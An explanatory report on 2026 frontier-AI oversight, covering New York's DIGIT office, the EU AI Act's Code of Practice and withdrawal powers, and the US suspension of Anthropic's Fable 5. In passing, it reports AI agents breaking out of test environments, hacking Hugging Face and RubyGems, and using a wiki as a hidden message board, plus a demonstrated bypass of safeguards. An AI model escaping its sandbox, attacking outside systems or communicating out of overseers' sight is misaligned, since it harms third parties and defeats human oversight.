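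Before operating in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement giving its names, addresses and contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and most such companies will have none. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important information changes.

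The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. This is negligible for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. The attorney general can also seek the larger penalties, which gives companies more reason to file.

### An office that can write rules

California's law sends reports to an emergency services agency with no general power to make rules. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has years of experience with cyber incident reports. DIGIT can adopt any rules it needs to carry out the act. It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and large developers pay its costs.

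This rulemaking power could make the disclosures much more useful. DIGIT might require a follow-up report on what caused an incident and how the company fixed it, or make developers present their risk estimates in a common format so that outsiders could compare them. It might also require developers to report stolen weights when nobody has been hurt, restoring a requirement that the amendment removed. A developer could challenge such a rule by arguing that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower list. It is also unclear whether a developer could be penalized for failing to send documents required only by DIGIT's rules, because the act's penalties apply to documents required "under this article."

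DIGIT probably could not bring back the release ban, because its rules have to implement the act, and the act sets no standard that a model must meet before launch. New York's highest court enforced a similar limit on an agency's power in 2014, when it struck down New York City's cap on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. DIGIT also has no power to demand access to an unreleased model, delay a launch or order a withdrawal. As in California, the attorney general might still seek an injunction under a general business law against a developer that broke a rule.

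The state is still staffing DIGIT, its AI oversight office. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November, DIGIT opened the portal where large developers register, and Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. 張 reports that the state wants the centre to bring together more than 80 researchers. They could test public models as any customer can, but would need a developer's consent to test a model before launch.

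The attorney general's new unit, which will sue developers that break the law, was also still hiring in November, according to EconoTimes. DIGIT does not seem to have proposed any rules as of early December 2026. Its first annual report, which can recommend changes to the act, is not due until 2028.

Hochul may want stronger powers before then. At the September announcement, after several cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments, she suggested the state could look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) presents the idea as following California's lead while Congress fails to act. A kill switch would ensure that a developer can shut a model down, but the legislature would still have to decide who may order a shutdown. The act Hochul signed in December 2025 would have let a court order one.

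## The EU Code of Practice and the Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to have a frontier model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The disclosure-based frontier AI laws in California and New York give no official that power. But the EU, unlike China, doesn't require a company to get approval before launching a model. The company assesses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and reports to the Commission around the time of launch.

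### A binding act and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places four main binding duties on the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

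The vagueness was deliberate. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that specific rules for a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. European standards bodies normally supply the detail, but they can take years. The AI Office instead had 13 independent experts lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties for these models began to apply, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

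A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet them. The Commission can still fine a company that has signed, but it takes the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

The Code is much more detailed than California's SB 53, but breaking it leads less directly to penalties. A large Californian developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, whereas a signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has not necessarily violated the Act. To fine the signatory, the Commission would have to show that it also failed in one of its legal duties, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

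### Notice at 10^25 operations

A model is in the systemic risk category under *Article 51* if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The hypothetical 2.8-trillion-parameter Moonshot model discussed earlier would take about 6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

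Soder and Prović estimate that about 33 models exceeded 10^25 in July 2025, and contrast this with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters wanted to cover. One provider can have several such models, so the mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest. But it will tend to grow as computing power gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it can do without a new act of parliament.

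The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can begin before a model reaches the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the Act's text, also counts from when "it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance.

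At peak speed, 50,000 A100 chips would need between ten and eleven weeks for a run of 10^26 operations, and would pass 10^25 after just over a week. The notice would be due about three weeks into the run at the latest, with more than seven weeks of training left. A company that has planned the whole run already knows it will pass the threshold, so its two-week deadline for giving notice may pass before training begins.

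A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is insufficient. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

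### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Together with the Act, it produces this sequence:

| When | What the provider does | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it | Notifies the Commission | Act |
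| Within four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before launch | Confirms its safety framework | Code |
| Within five business days of confirming the framework | Gives the AI Office the unredacted text | Code |
| At set points during development and use | Runs lighter evaluations | Code |
| Before launch | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable | Code |
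| At launch or shortly after | Sends the AI Office a report on the model | Code |
| After launch | Monitors the model and reports serious incidents | Act and Code |

The framework explains how the provider will assess and limit systemic risks. It divides each risk into levels, describes the precautions for each level, and estimates when the provider's models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far. It also names who is responsible for what, and describes how advice from outsiders, including governments, affects the provider's decisions. The AI Office gets the full text, without the redactions that SB 53 allows.

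The provider then lists the risks that its model could pose, drawing on past incidents, the model's properties and guidance from the AI Office. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The evaluations test whether those scenarios are realistic. Methods include benchmarks, hostile testing, uplift studies, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in case the model can do something nobody thought to look for. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in either words or numbers.

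Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests, many of them automated, at points that it sets in its framework. A new test might be due after a certain time, after more training, or when the model gets more users, new tools or more computing power for its answers. Testing after an increase in computing power partly meets Ansari's objection that legal thresholds exclude the computation a model uses to answer. The Act's threshold still excludes it, so a model that stays below 10^25 may never be covered, but a model that is already covered should be tested again when its provider lets it reason for longer.

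The provider then decides whether to go ahead. It must have defined measurable risk levels, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because a capability may appear only after the tests, testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous once it can complete half of a set of simulated network attacks. If its testers think they might be missing much of the model's ability, the company should stop well before the measured score reaches 50%.

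Signatories promise to continue development or release only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model's use or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. The promise could therefore oblige a company to stop training a model. This is stronger than anything SB 53 requires, and on paper it resembles the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York dropped. But a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable under New York's original act, whereas under the Code the provider chooses the risk levels, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. A company with lax criteria could therefore launch a dangerous model without breaking its promise.

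Outside evaluators are a partial check. The Code calls for independent evaluations before launch, but excuses a provider if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. After launch, the provider must give enough independent researchers free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards. It may not take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and it must normally let them publish within 30 business days.

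The provider puts the results in a model report, along with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and any reports from outside evaluators. The overview says this report is due before release, while Soder and Prović write that the provider can submit it when the model reaches the market or shortly afterwards. Either way, the AI Office has little or no time to read the report before the public can use the model, and the provider does not have to wait for a reply.

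The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework within days of a launch because both documents were public. If a company published only what the Code requires, a similar group might lack the documents needed to check whether the company had followed its framework.

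The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day deadline applies to thefts of model weights even if nobody gets hurt, a case that both American state laws miss. The Code protects whistleblowers less than California's law does. Soder and Prović point out that the final text refers only to an existing EU directive, which probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

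### What the Commission can order

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the AI Office can use in turn. It can demand documents and other information from a provider. If these aren't enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can then request measures.

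*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its legal duties, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction limits who can get the model, a withdrawal ends further supply, and a recall also covers customers who already have it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request.

Under the article, the Commission can ask for steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. Read literally, the article would let the Commission have a model withdrawn without testing it first, as long as this was "necessary and appropriate". A company that lost the European market this way would surely argue in court that the Commission should have tried a milder measure.

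Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Article 101 of the Act also sets the 3% limit for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures.

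Most cases will probably end before the Commission imposes a fine. The AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. EU competition law has a similar procedure, in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission makes no formal finding that they broke the law. This is quicker than litigation, and when a model already on sale is dangerous, acting quickly may matter more than establishing that the provider broke the law.

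The Commission might try to use Article 93 to stop a launch in advance, since a provider has to give notice of a large model early and the power to restrict supply is broad. But the notice mainly shows that the model has crossed the threshold, and the report on its dangers arrives around launch day. The Commission would then need time to read the report, perhaps test the model, and hear from the company. A dangerous model would probably be on sale for weeks before a withdrawal. If the model runs on the company's own servers, a late withdrawal still ends its use in Europe, though not elsewhere.

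### Signatories, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies can sign individual chapters of the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

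Article 55 still applies to Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect to receive more requests for information and to provide more detail. Latham & Watkins expects the AI Office to look for comparable standards from non-signatories, but notes that holding them to the Code itself would make it mandatory in practice. For most large companies, signing is probably less work than developing and defending an alternative.

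The same rules apply to Chinese developers whose models reach the European market, including as downloadable weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. A company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot therefore has to assess and reduce the risks of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and explain its methods to the AI Office.

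Enforcing these duties would be hard. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, which gives the AI Office a point of contact. But the threat of a fine is weak if a company has few assets or customers in Europe, and a recall can't retrieve published weights. The Commission has the most influence over foreign companies that want to keep selling a service to Europeans.

### Models that stay inside the company

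The Act is a product law, so most of its duties depend on whether a company has placed or will place a model on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that are still in research, development or prototyping.

The Act still covers internal use that is essential to a product offered to others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model only to speed up its own research would probably say that neither condition applies. The Commission could reply that a model which writes most of the code for a commercial product is essential to that product. No court seems to have ruled on this.

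The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about whether the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release, because the Act relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

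The Commission's view is strongest for models that a company later releases. The duty to give notice can begin before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before launch. Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can also ask what the company did while developing it. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions that a provider builds from the same pre-training run as one model, so the rules could apply to a test version of a model already on sale. The Commission's view is weakest for a model that its developer never releases, because the Act's definition seems to exclude it.

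Even if the Act does apply, withdrawing a model that has never been on the market would achieve nothing. The power to require precautions in testing would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's access to the internet until its developer had fixed the safety problems. But the power to require such steps depends on an evaluation of the model, which might not happen until after an accident.

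### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office talked privately with providers for a year before it could impose fines. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for when they aren't enough. In August 2026 the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

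The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares cites. The questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after launch. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests were a routine check of the whole industry. Christoph had recommended such a check in May so that the Office would find problems before they became accepted practice.

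Incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems during tests soon made the job more urgent. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

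Incident reporting was patchy. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not formally reported an incident in May in which agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers made the May incident public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

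OpenAI also didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event. The Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported, but it is unclear how serious an incident has to be. Latham & Watkins had noticed a year earlier that the Code left the criteria open. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A test based on harm excludes cases where an agent escapes but does no damage, though such a case may be the most useful warning a regulator can get.

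On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. According to Euronews, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises, the Office sent them because it considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. These closely match the topics of the August requests, so it is unclear whether the Office had sent the companies anything new.

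The Commission has also drafted rules of procedure for such cases (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, but the total could not exceed ten years. Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have used these powers to fine a provider of a general-purpose model or to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The private talks may have changed what companies do, but the public can't check this.

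### An enforcement unit of 36 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect. Anthropic alone has given six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. At six people per company, the whole unit could watch six companies, with nobody left to answer complaints or prepare a case for court. The AI Office also now supervises AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms.

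Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote that requests for information are a necessary first step but aren't enough to enforce the Act.

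The Commission replies that it already has "everything in place". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) points to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and to a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will support the testing of models. The panel helps because the Office can appoint its members to evaluate a model. But Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to test frontier models, and the companies, METR and national institutes all want them.

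A fairer defence is that four months is a short time. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened its first case, against X, within months of the law's duties taking effect in August 2023, but didn't issue its first fine, €120 million against X, until December 2025, even though it was larger than the AI Office's team and had years of experience with competition cases.

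That pace suits a social network, which is still running when the case ends, but frontier developers replace their models every few months. Pandit told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. After two years there might be no model left for the Commission to withdraw, though it could still fine the company, and the draft rules would give it time to do so.

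## June 2026: the United States suspends two released models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide. The government acted under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. No AI statute gave it this power. The order came seven weeks before the European Commission's power to withdraw a model took effect.

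### From Mythos to Fable 5

In April, Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions. It restricted the release voluntarily, warning that the model was too good at finding security flaws in software for wider distribution. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

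The federal government was meanwhile seeking early access to such models. It postponed an executive order on the subject in late May, and President Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. As part of the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were advanced enough to be covered.

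The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", although King & Spalding, a law firm, describes the arrangement as access before public release. If a company lets selected firms use a model for a month before opening it to everyone, officials could have access about two months before the public. They could not use the order to hold the model back, because Section 3(c) rules out reading the arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House said at the time that overseeing models would be government overreach.

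Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and well before the agencies' deadline of 1 August. The new arrangement therefore did not exist yet, but Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required this approval, and the claim comes from Anthropic's side.

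The two products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic called it more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened for dangerous requests, including ones about cyberattacks and biology, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that they would also catch dangerous ones that were only slightly disguised. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

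### The letter from the Commerce Department

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

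The restriction covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Reports of the letter differ on how far Lutnick explained the decision. Bloomberg wrote that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters wrote that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The reports can both be accurate, because he could have cited the risk without giving evidence for it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

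*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, relays a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

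In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said that the flaws the testers had found with Fable 5 were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, so withdrawing models whenever somebody found a narrow gap would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

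This last argument is a good one. Leading models routinely turn out to have such gaps, so the mere existence of a gap is a bad test. But the argument leaves open how serious this gap was, which outsiders could not judge without the evidence. Anthropic was also hardly neutral, since it had confidentially filed to go public when investors valued it at more than $900 billion.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had in June and the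 improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, either CAISI changed its mind or the department acted on something other than CAISI's view of the safeguards. The government has not published an assessment that would show which explanation is correct.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the worry was who would use the models, since the partners were known organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

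The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interferes more often with harmless programming work. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had exposed none of the model's special cyber abilities. It said that several weaker models had found the same flaws in its tests, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an American order to Anthropic could not restrict.

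Neither the government nor Anthropic published the standard that Anthropic had to meet. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from his post what it would need to fix, or how thoroughly.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for such findings. Their proposal would score a way around a model's safeguards on four things:

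- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on at least the first of these, because weaker models could do the same. By Sacks's account, it would presumably score high. A shared scale would at least have shown what the two sides disagreed about, but one written mainly by companies would not bind the government.

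Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. These commitments remain voluntary.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Companies usually check whether their products are on a control list, but BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export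 Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the directive used a familiar type of letter but was unprecedented in breadth.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for that concern. But the letter covered foreign persons everywhere, not just in the countries the section specifies.

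The government also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the model's weights don't leave the servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For foreign users in the United States, the dispute is therefore about whether letting someone question a model "releases" it.

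The precedents mostly favour Anthropic. BIS said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that current law doesn't cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

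One of the government's two main replies is that foreign laboratories could copy a model's abilities by distillation, which would make access to its answers almost as good as access to its weights. The Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as a deemed export under the regulations.

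Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. An answer containing such instructions could then be an export even if the model itself was not. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

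Export law fits best where a foreigner has access to the weights themselves. For a hosted model, the foreigners with that access are mainly the developer's own employees, and barring them could remove some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Three days after the order, before the letter's text was public, Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Review's judgment looks better supported, at least for ordinary users. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls this use of export law unprecedented.

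Anthropic did not challenge the department's authority in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Even if the department's authority is doubtful, such a letter can still be effective, because a company that receives one on a Friday evening will probably obey before it considers suing.

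### Voluntary testing, with a threat behind it

The suspension changed what the executive order meant in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI said that it was releasing its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they skip the order's voluntary process, S&P Global reported.

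HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a review is. In its written rules, China's filing system also looked like a registration, but officials went on to use it to hold back launches. Chinese companies can at least read the standard testers apply, while the American cyber benchmark is classified and the threat behind it depends on a disputed reading of export law. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and the government still suspended the model three days later.

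A government could reasonably review models carefully before launch and also keep the power to withdraw them, because users or partners may later find something that testers missed. The June order worked within hours because Anthropic ran both models as services. The way the government made the decision is much harder to defend. Kessler said that BIS does not necessarily send "is informed" letters to other departments for review, as it does with licence applications, and that it had not done so with this one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

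The lack of published criteria also led people to suspect favouritism. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were concerned about such models more widely. However, the government has never publicly explained why it sent OpenAI a request but gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties.

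Anthropic's statement said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A few days before the letter, Dario Amodei had similarly proposed that the government block models that a third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and procedure if the government is going to suspend and restore models.

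### The House bills

On 4 June, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had already published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft covered subjects from frontier models to AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

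The draft would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that this greatly expands an idea from a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). States could still have regulated how people use or deploy models. That distinction is hard to apply to a law such as SB 53, which requires a safety framework covering a model's whole life but a transparency report only at deployment. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

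The sponsors then introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same plan. The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies developers differently from California's SB 53. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would include some start-ups whose revenue is too low for SB 53's fuller duties.

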